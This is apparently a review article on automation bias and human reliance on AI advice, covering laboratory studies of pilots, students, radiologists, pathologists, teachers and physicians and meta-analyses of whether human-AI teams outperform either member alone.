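On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it over instruments they knew to be accurate, so their opinions of the aid don't explain their mistakes in any simple way, and lowering those opinions further might not have helped. Students who made more of both kinds of error were more likely to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the monitoring.

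In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors. Students worked alone or in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Neither the prompt nor the second person reduced either kind of error, and neither did training students that they must verify each instruction. Students taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs is weak evidence against having a second checker, because the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to do at the same time and there were only 48 crews of each size.

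Professional pilots also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays airline-style scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in a related study in which pilots flew in pairs.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Other laboratory work gives a figure close to the estimate of one failure in five. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on warning systems, gives about 75% reliability as the point below which an aid stops helping. Citing Wickens and Dixon (2007) among others, it adds that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the two together usually do better than the person alone, but worse than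 if the person had followed the aid every time.

Two equally reliable aids can affect people differently if one tends to raise false alarms and the other tends to miss faults. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had people fly simulated drones while searching the ground and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Two groups had monitoring aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to missed faults. People with the aid that missed faults took their eyes off the ground search, as one would expect if they no longer felt safe when it was silent. People with the aid that raised false alarms were slower to look at the aircraft's systems when an alarm sounded.

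False alarms lead people to ignore true ones. Each false alarm interrupts other work, and the person who responds finds nothing wrong. When faults are rare, most alarms may be false even if the detector is good, so finishing the other task first is usually harmless. But a true alarm sounds the same as a false one, so it gets the same slow response. If a designer makes the alarm less sensitive to avoid this, it will miss more faults, and users must then check the system themselves.

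People can also make too little use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgments with an aid that also showed how certain each answer was. An aid this sensitive would be right about 93% of the time if yes and no were equally common and it was not biased toward either answer. The human-aid teams still performed poorly, close to the least efficient of the strategies the researchers modelled for combining the two judgments. They were also much less efficient than pairs of people working together. These participants had no other task to distract them, which may help explain why they relied on their own judgment more than the pilots and students in the monitoring experiments did.

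### More automation and worse failures

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the task or did more of the work within a stage. More automated systems tended to have better routine performance (average rank correlation of 0.51) but worse performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (correlation of −0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

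The harm seemed most likely when automation selected the action rather than only analysing information. NASA lecture slides give the example of a collision-avoidance aid for pilots, which can help the pilot assess the situation by displaying nearby aircraft, or only the most threatening one, or can select the action for her by announcing "climb". A likely reason for the difference is that a pilot who must choose for herself has to work out where the other aircraft are, and she still knows this if the aid fails.

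The evidence for the harm is limited. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Performance fell with more automation in five of them, showed no relation in two and rose slightly in the other two.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off. They also doubt that researchers can predict performance in complex systems from experiments on simpler ones, because they think the two differ in kind. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who include three of the meta-analysis's four authors, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study was not a proper test. One null result cannot rule out the effect in real control rooms,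 but it makes the meta-analysis a weak basis for predicting what will happen there.

### From the simulator to present AI

In these experiments, researchers know the right answer to every event and can present the same events with and without the machine. This lets them identify causes, such as competing tasks or unchanging reliability, that are hard to separate in ordinary work. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, extends Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents.

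The failure rates in the complacency experiments don't carry over to real use. Even with the more reliable version of the software, participants had to catch a fault that the software missed every five minutes on average, whereas someone who approves an agent's actions may go weeks without seeing a dangerous one. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could also limit performance with software that was 99% reliable or better, but did not test this. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, each participant would need to handle 20,000 events to encounter 20 failures. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead studied the first failure after a run of correct performance. This is closer to real use but yields only one such observation per person.

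The low stakes and inexperienced participants may bias the results, since a trained operator with lives at risk might check the gauges more often than a student in a simulation. But the operator might also become bored over months of uneventful work, which a study lasting an hour or two cannot show. Evidence from driving is also mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

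The largest difference may be that Skitka's students could check against instruments that were always right, so a glance was enough to expose a wrong instruction. A person reading an AI agent's account of its own work often has no such instrument, and may accept errors even after a careful check. A gauge-watching experiment cannot measure those errors.

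## Laboratory experiments on taking advice from AI

In most experiments on advice, people see a recommendation and must decide how much to change their own judgment, with no trustworthy instrument to check it against. Two well-known papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about how people respond when the advice comes from an algorithm.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how well business school students had done, using details from their applications such as test scores and interview ratings. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. In the first of five studies, the researchers randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out, another saw the model's forecasts and how those turned out, a third did both, and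 a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four studies that tested this, this was true even of people who had seen that the model's forecasts were more accurate than the human ones. This also happened when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

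Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, since its forecasts of student success were off by an average of 23 percentile points. But people's own forecasts were off by 27, and seeing those errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Most people who rated the model and the human equally still bet on the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the reverse in a series of experiments. People made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their answer. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, whether they were estimating a quantity from a picture or forecasting the popularity of songs. Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice*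 reports that people guessing someone's weight moved 45% of the way towards advice labelled as an algorithm's and 30% towards advice labelled as a human's.

Differences in participants' experience with the algorithm explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model's results also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. So the two papers agree about people who are new to an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people often expect algorithms to perform almost perfectly and lose trust quickly when they see an error.

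People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that this preference was weaker when the alternative was people's own estimate rather than another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. A comparison across Dietvorst and colleagues' studies shows that people were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, although seeing it err made them less willing in both cases.

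The form of the decision also differed. Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to one source, while Logg and colleagues let them move their estimates part of the way toward the advice. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice 45% of the weight and her own estimate 55% would count as appreciating the algorithm if she gave a human adviser only 30%. If she had to choose one source, she might well choose herself and count as averse to the algorithm.

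The type of task explains less about whether people take an algorithm's advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists subjective and emotional tasks among the causes of aversion, because people think algorithms overlook individual circumstances. But Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person even when forecasting romantic attraction.

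Neither result alone shows whether people rely on algorithms too much or too little. If an adviser's estimate is as accurate as one's own and its errors are independent, the best answer is the average of the two. That means shifting 50% of the way toward the advice, so even a 45% shift is slightly too small. People can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still give both too little weight.

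### Chatbots that give wrong answers

Unlike these statistical models, a language model can answer almost any question in fluent prose, usually without showing how often it has been right on similar ones. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on how people respond when such answers are wrong. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had found to be wrong on these questions almost every time. In all but the first experiment, the researchers showed participants recorded answers from the model.

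With no reward for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people who had it. In one experiment, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% with AI. The AI group gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

These figures don't show whether AI makes people less accurate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions so that the model would fail. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but were often right on the other five. Someone who copied a model that got five of the six right would score 83%, three times the score of people working alone. Following the model's wrong answers was a wrong acceptance, but not necessarily over-reliance, because participants had no way of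 knowing how the questions were chosen and could reasonably expect a chatbot to know more about films than they did.

Participants also gained nothing by declining to answer when there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so in three of the experiments Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first of these experiments, people with the AI still declined only 2% of the questions, compared with 21% for people without it. The two groups' accuracy rates imply an average loss over six questions of about 38 cents with the AI and 8 cents without it.

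Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so they were acting sensibly on a mistaken belief. Reminding people of the payments before every question had a modest effect. With these reminders, people with the AI answered "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. The results were almost the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

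The money made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice less often and gave more correct answers. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured the effect of right and wrong advice. Their 1,372 participants worked on puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, each with a short explanation.

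In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

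The figure of 80% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves, and people without it got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some of those who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have given it anyway. Participants did not record an answer before seeing the chatbot's, so the results don't show how many changed their minds. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm.

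Even so, the chatbot helped on balance. It raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 14 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed constant, it would improve overall accuracy whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be the best choice. Their evidence that participants didn't scrutinize the advice is also indirect, because they recorded participants' answers but not how participants reached them. A participant may have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing.

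In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not merely more suspicious. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback was responsible.

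| Share of puzzles solved | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The reward and feedback improved accuracy in every row of the table, but they did not reduce the harm from a wrong chatbot answer. Compared with working alone, having a chatbot that was wrong lowered people's accuracy by about 12 points without the reward and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. Each person attempted only one puzzle alone, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

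### Confidence in AI-assisted answers

In both sets of experiments, people with access to AI were more confident than their answers justified. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants were well calibrated without AI. When accuracy was not rewarded, they rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right. With AI, their confidence rose to 76 and their accuracy fell to 10%.

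Shaw and Nave found a smaller change. In their first experiment, people without the chatbot rated their confidence at 65%, compared with 77% for those who had it. If these ratings are read as estimates of the share of puzzles people had solved, the first group overestimated by about 20 points and the second by about 26, so most of the overconfidence was present without AI. Among people with the chatbot, those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

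In the experiment where people rated their confidence on each item, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. This is a problem for any safeguard that depends on users asking for help when they feel unsure. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

Shaw and Nave also found that people who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers. But they asked about trust after the puzzles, so people's experience with the chatbot may have influenced how much trust they reported.

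### Agreement that adds no evidence

People can also become too confident because an AI agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes "correlation neglect", in which people treat an AI's opinion as independent of their own even though both rest partly on the same evidence.

Suppose a doctor thinks, before seeing any evidence, that a fracture and no fracture are equally likely. An X-ray suggests a fracture, and such X-rays are right 80% of the time, so this evidence favors a fracture by 4 to 1. Her physical examination suggests no fracture, and such examinations are right 90% of the time, so this evidence favors no fracture by 9 to 1. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the combined odds of a fracture are 4 to 9, or a 31% chance, so she should conclude that there probably isn't one.

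An AI tool that is right 80% of the time then reads the same X-ray and reports a fracture. If the tool used only information she has already taken into account, the chance of a fracture is still 31%. But if she treats its report as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again, raising them to 16 to 9, or a 64% chance. She then wrongly changes her conclusion and decides that a fracture is more likely than not.

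A less accurate tool might have done less damage. If it had been right only two times in three, she would have multiplied the odds by 2, reached 8 to 9 and kept her conclusion. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make someone who makes this mistake less accurate. Under-trust can offset the mistake. If the doctor had given the 80% tool only a quarter of the weight she thought it deserved, she would have put the chance of a fracture at about 39% and correctly concluded that there probably wasn't one.

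The same paper estimates a similar weight for real users, using ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered test questions with help from a chatbot. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 points, but they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would have. The estimated gain from correcting their trust was about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Both models date from 2024.

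These users relied on AI too little in the same general kind of task in which Shaw and Nave's participants copied wrong answers. The two results are compatible because someone can ignore much of what a good source offers and still accept many of its errors, as Carl did with the X-ray software. Unlike the 21-point gain, the estimate of a quarter depends on the model's assumptions about how people combine evidence.

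### A biased adviser and rare diseases

People may also reject most of an AI's correct advice when it gives one answer too often. In the class-imbalance experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people in the UK judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. Each person used two systems. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers selected 60 cases for each system so that both were right exactly half the time.

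People who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice 55% of the time with the balanced system, but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the systematic errors and stopped relying on the system. They link this to the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues observed.

But people still took some of the unbalanced system's advice. When its advice was wrong, they gave up a correct answer about 25% of the time, twice as often as they accepted its correct advice. If they had only become reluctant to change their answers, the two rates should have been similar.

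The instructions may explain part of the result. They described dengue as very rare and mentioned only six locally acquired cases in Europe, but the cases chosen for the unbalanced system included many dengue patients. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to doubt a diagnosis of dengue, even when the researchers scored it as correct, so many of these wrong rejections may not have been under-reliance.

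During the session, people using the unbalanced system also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice on a case, while those using the balanced system became less likely to do so. An AI's errors can therefore influence a user's judgment on cases where she has not yet consulted it, so her first answer is not a fully independent check on the AI.

### The same grade under two labels

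In these experiments, people responded both to what the advice said and to the fact that it came from an AI. To separate the two, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers identical student work with the same wrong grade and changed only whether the label attributed the grade to an AI or a person. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, and in the harsh version, work worth eight points had a grade of five. The exercise included all the information teachers needed to work out the correct score.

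The researchers measured how far the teachers' revised grades were from fair ones. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that for harsh grades, this gap was 22% larger when the grade was labeled as AI-generated. For example, an average gap of 1 point when teachers thought a person had assigned the grade would grow to about 1.2 points when they thought an AI had. The difference is modest, but the label must have caused it, because the work and the error were the same in both cases.

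When the wrong grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. A general tendency to defer to AI does not easily explain this, because it should have made teachers more likely to accept lenient grades too. Teachers may think of a machine as strict but consistent, and so find a harsh grade from it more believable, but this is only a guess.

*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes teachers whose stated distrust of AI would have been a poor guide to what they did, since they let its harsh errors stand. Skitka's students showed a similar mismatch between opinion and behavior with their flight aid.

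### What a single session can measure

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence about causes. But, as with the monitoring experiments, their error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers about half the time, while a working tool might get one question in a hundred wrong.

The usual ways of checking advice are often missing too. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked up the answers. An office worker can search the web or ask a colleague, and may have more reason to do so than these participants. Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, paid a basic fee of 30 pence, with at most 60 cents more at stake.

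Participants also have little time in a session to learn what a system does badly. Those in Dietvorst and colleagues' study saw 10 or 15 forecasts and learned the true result right after each one. After hundreds of forecasts, they might have come to see that the model was better, or they might have stopped looking at its forecasts. Many real users would learn more slowly because they never find out which answers were wrong. Von Felten and colleagues' experiment shows that repeated advice can make people's judgment drift within 120 cases, but it doesn't show whether the drift would last or grow over months of work.

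The language models in these experiments are already dated, but this matters less than it would in a test of the models themselves, because the researchers deliberately supplied the wrong answers. How people respond to a confident error may change more slowly than how often models make one. But the kind of error may also change. A few seconds of arithmetic can expose a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, while a specialist could need hours to find a mistake in a long legal analysis.

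Organisations can also correct errors in ways that an experiment leaves out. A real student who gets a grade of five for work worth eight can complain, and the teacher may then notice the mistake. A student whose grade is too high has little reason to complain, so lenient errors might go uncorrected even in a real school.

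## Whether people with AI do better than either alone

A hospital that buys diagnostic software wants to know whether its doctors will do better with it than either the doctors or the software would alone. Answering this requires measuring the people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which many experiments don't do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured all three. On average, the teams did worse than the better of their two members, so they did not achieve complementary performance.

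Across 370 comparisons, teams of people and AI scored lower on average than their better member did alone. The average difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. It lets researchers compare experiments that use different scoring systems. If the better member averaged 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would average 77.7, and the true average deficit would probably be between 0.7 and 3.9 points.

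That interval applies only to the average. About 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than from chance, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will do.

Teams did much better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64, or 6.4 points on the same test. This comparison is more useful where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to a machine. But the figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments were more likely to be published if the team beat the person. They found no such signs when comparing teams with their better member.

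The comparison with the better member is also slightly unfair to teams because the "better" member is whichever one scored higher in the experiment. If a person and an AI are equally good, luck decides which one scores higher and raises the score the team has to beat. This cannot explain much of the deficit where one member was far ahead of the other.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the result does not cover any work with later models.

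### Who is better at the start

| Comparison with the better member alone | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI at the start | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people at the start | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Teams usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same across different tasks. On classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 percentage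 points below the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would mean less discrimination loss in Guo and colleagues' framework. But a simpler possible explanation for the hotel result is that people were so much weaker than the AI that they had almost nothing to add, as in the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

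Even so, the hotel team did much better than people alone. Across the experiments, people gained more from an AI that was better than they were (a g of 0.74 over working alone). A strong AI can therefore help its user a great deal and still do better alone. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and the −0.54 for those tasks will become more relevant than the overall average of −0.23.

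The type of task also mattered. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and about 10% involved creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams did worse than the better of humans or AI alone on decisions and seemed to do better on creation, although the interval for creation includes zero. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) states that creative collaborations were often better than the best of humans or AI working independently, but the pooled figure for creation came from only 34 comparisons and is too weak to support that claim.

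Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit a division of labour. For example, a person can supply the idea for an image while the AI fills in the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide very little evidence about whether dividing the task helps.

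### Whether feedback changes the conclusion

People in these experiments had little chance to learn what the AI was good at. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis to see what participants could have learned from. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback.

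Teams with feedback had an average effect size (g) of 0.12 relative to their better member working alone, compared with −0.17 for teams without feedback. The evidence for a real difference is weak. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not.

The pattern was much clearer in experiments where the AI explained its answers. Teams with explanations but no feedback averaged −0.31, and teams with both averaged 0.30. A plausible reason is that explanations help only once people have learned which kinds accompany wrong answers. But the 0.30 average comes from just 24 comparisons, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In the other 74 comparisons with feedback, where the AI gave no explanation, Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback helped.

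None of these experiments randomly assigned which people received feedback. The experiments that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other features of the experiments one at a time, and the direction of the result held each time, but with only 10 papers they could not rule out every alternative. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment did assign feedback at random, and people who received it were better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers, but they were also paid for correct answers.

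The reanalysis therefore limits the original conclusion without overturning it. The deficit is well established for people who are new to an AI system and never learn how their decisions turned out, but much less certain for people who have worked with one system for months and see the results. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals. This would bring a team up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people would also have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

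### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, such as professionals and online volunteers, in how well they used AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well professionals use an AI by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers scored the radiologists' readings against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

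The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model that uses only the image. It was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have improved by copying its estimates. When the radiologists saw those estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and fell when the prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

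Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own, which the paper calls automation neglect. That mistake alone could not have made their judgments worse, because moving too little in the right direction still brings someone closer to the right answer. But they also showed correlation neglect, which means they counted the same evidence twice, as the doctor in the fracture example did with the X-ray.

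Low opinions of the AI do not explain the neglect very well. The radiologists had seen the AI's test results and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Even an ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' own would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI alone. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1, the AI scored 0.85 and a statistical combination of the two scored 0.88. Because the radiologists didn't achieve that gain, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output.

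### Experts who followed wrong advice

Radiologists can also follow an AI too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories that guide a patient's next steps. A simulated AI system, presented as real, suggested a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

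| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

(The last column assumes that these rates apply to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions among the 40.)

Wrong suggestions made even the very experienced group less accurate. Its members had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment. But all three groups also gave a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right (first column). Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70% on the 40 images, well above the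 inexperienced group. Compared with copying, that group lost about 14 points by rejecting correct suggestions and gained back only about 6 by overruling wrong ones.

The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how participants would have rated the images unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice, because it did not use a real product. After 10 correct suggestions in a row, participants had good reason to expect more correct ones.

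Experience made a larger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when an AI falsely reported an aneurysm in the same cases. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI. With only nine readers, the study is weak evidence that experience gives full protection, and Dratsch and colleagues' results contradict that conclusion.

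Real AI errors have a similar effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

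With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But a laboratory often needs to know only whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and Rosbach and colleagues used a common threshold of 25%. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In 29 cases, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one. So the changes of mind that could affect a patient's test were more often for the worse.

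The 7% figure is a share of all 560 judgments, including the many where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate would be higher if it counted only the cases where this error was possible. On the other hand, people's estimates vary from day to day, and nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the experts' 38 changes and 29 corrections might have happened anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts as reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, but on average the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own (0.44 compared with 0.55). Nearly equal weights would be close to ideal if the AI were as accurate as the expert on every image, but it was less accurate on some, and the experts moved towards its poor estimates too, though less strongly.

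A 10-second countdown made the experts give more weight to the AI. There were 19 of these harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of about 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it. The experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more when they felt more confident. More experienced experts relied on it less.

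### Physicians using GPT-4

Each of these systems did one narrow task, but a language model can discuss a whole case. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps physicians. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed them, and sensible next steps.

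Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have raised scores somewhat or lowered them slightly. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The physicians seem to have left much of its knowledge unused, even though everyone in the GPT-4 group whose records survived had used the model.

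Some of that loss may have come from how the physicians questioned GPT-4. The researchers refined their instructions to it in advance and entered each case together with its questions. The physicians had no such instructions, and 9 of the 25 who could use GPT-4 had used such a model at most once before, so they may have received worse answers than the ones that scored 92%. If so, telling them to trust GPT-4 more would have helped less than building good instructions into the software, which Goh and colleagues suggest as one option.

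The scoring could also have favoured the model, because it rewarded writing down each relevant finding, and physicians with GPT-4 spent less than nine minutes on a typical case. The trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 helped with the final diagnosis itself. Each case description already contained the history, the examination and the test results, whereas in a clinic somebody has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. The score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 could have replaced the physicians.

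GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might score higher on its own, but the trial gives no reason to expect physicians' scores to rise by the same amount.

### Whether a weaker human still adds safety

Average accuracy counts every error equally, so it isn't enough to decide whether a person should check a more accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology and bail decisions, rare errors can have extremely serious consequences, and that people may be worth including if they reduce the number of those errors, even where the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

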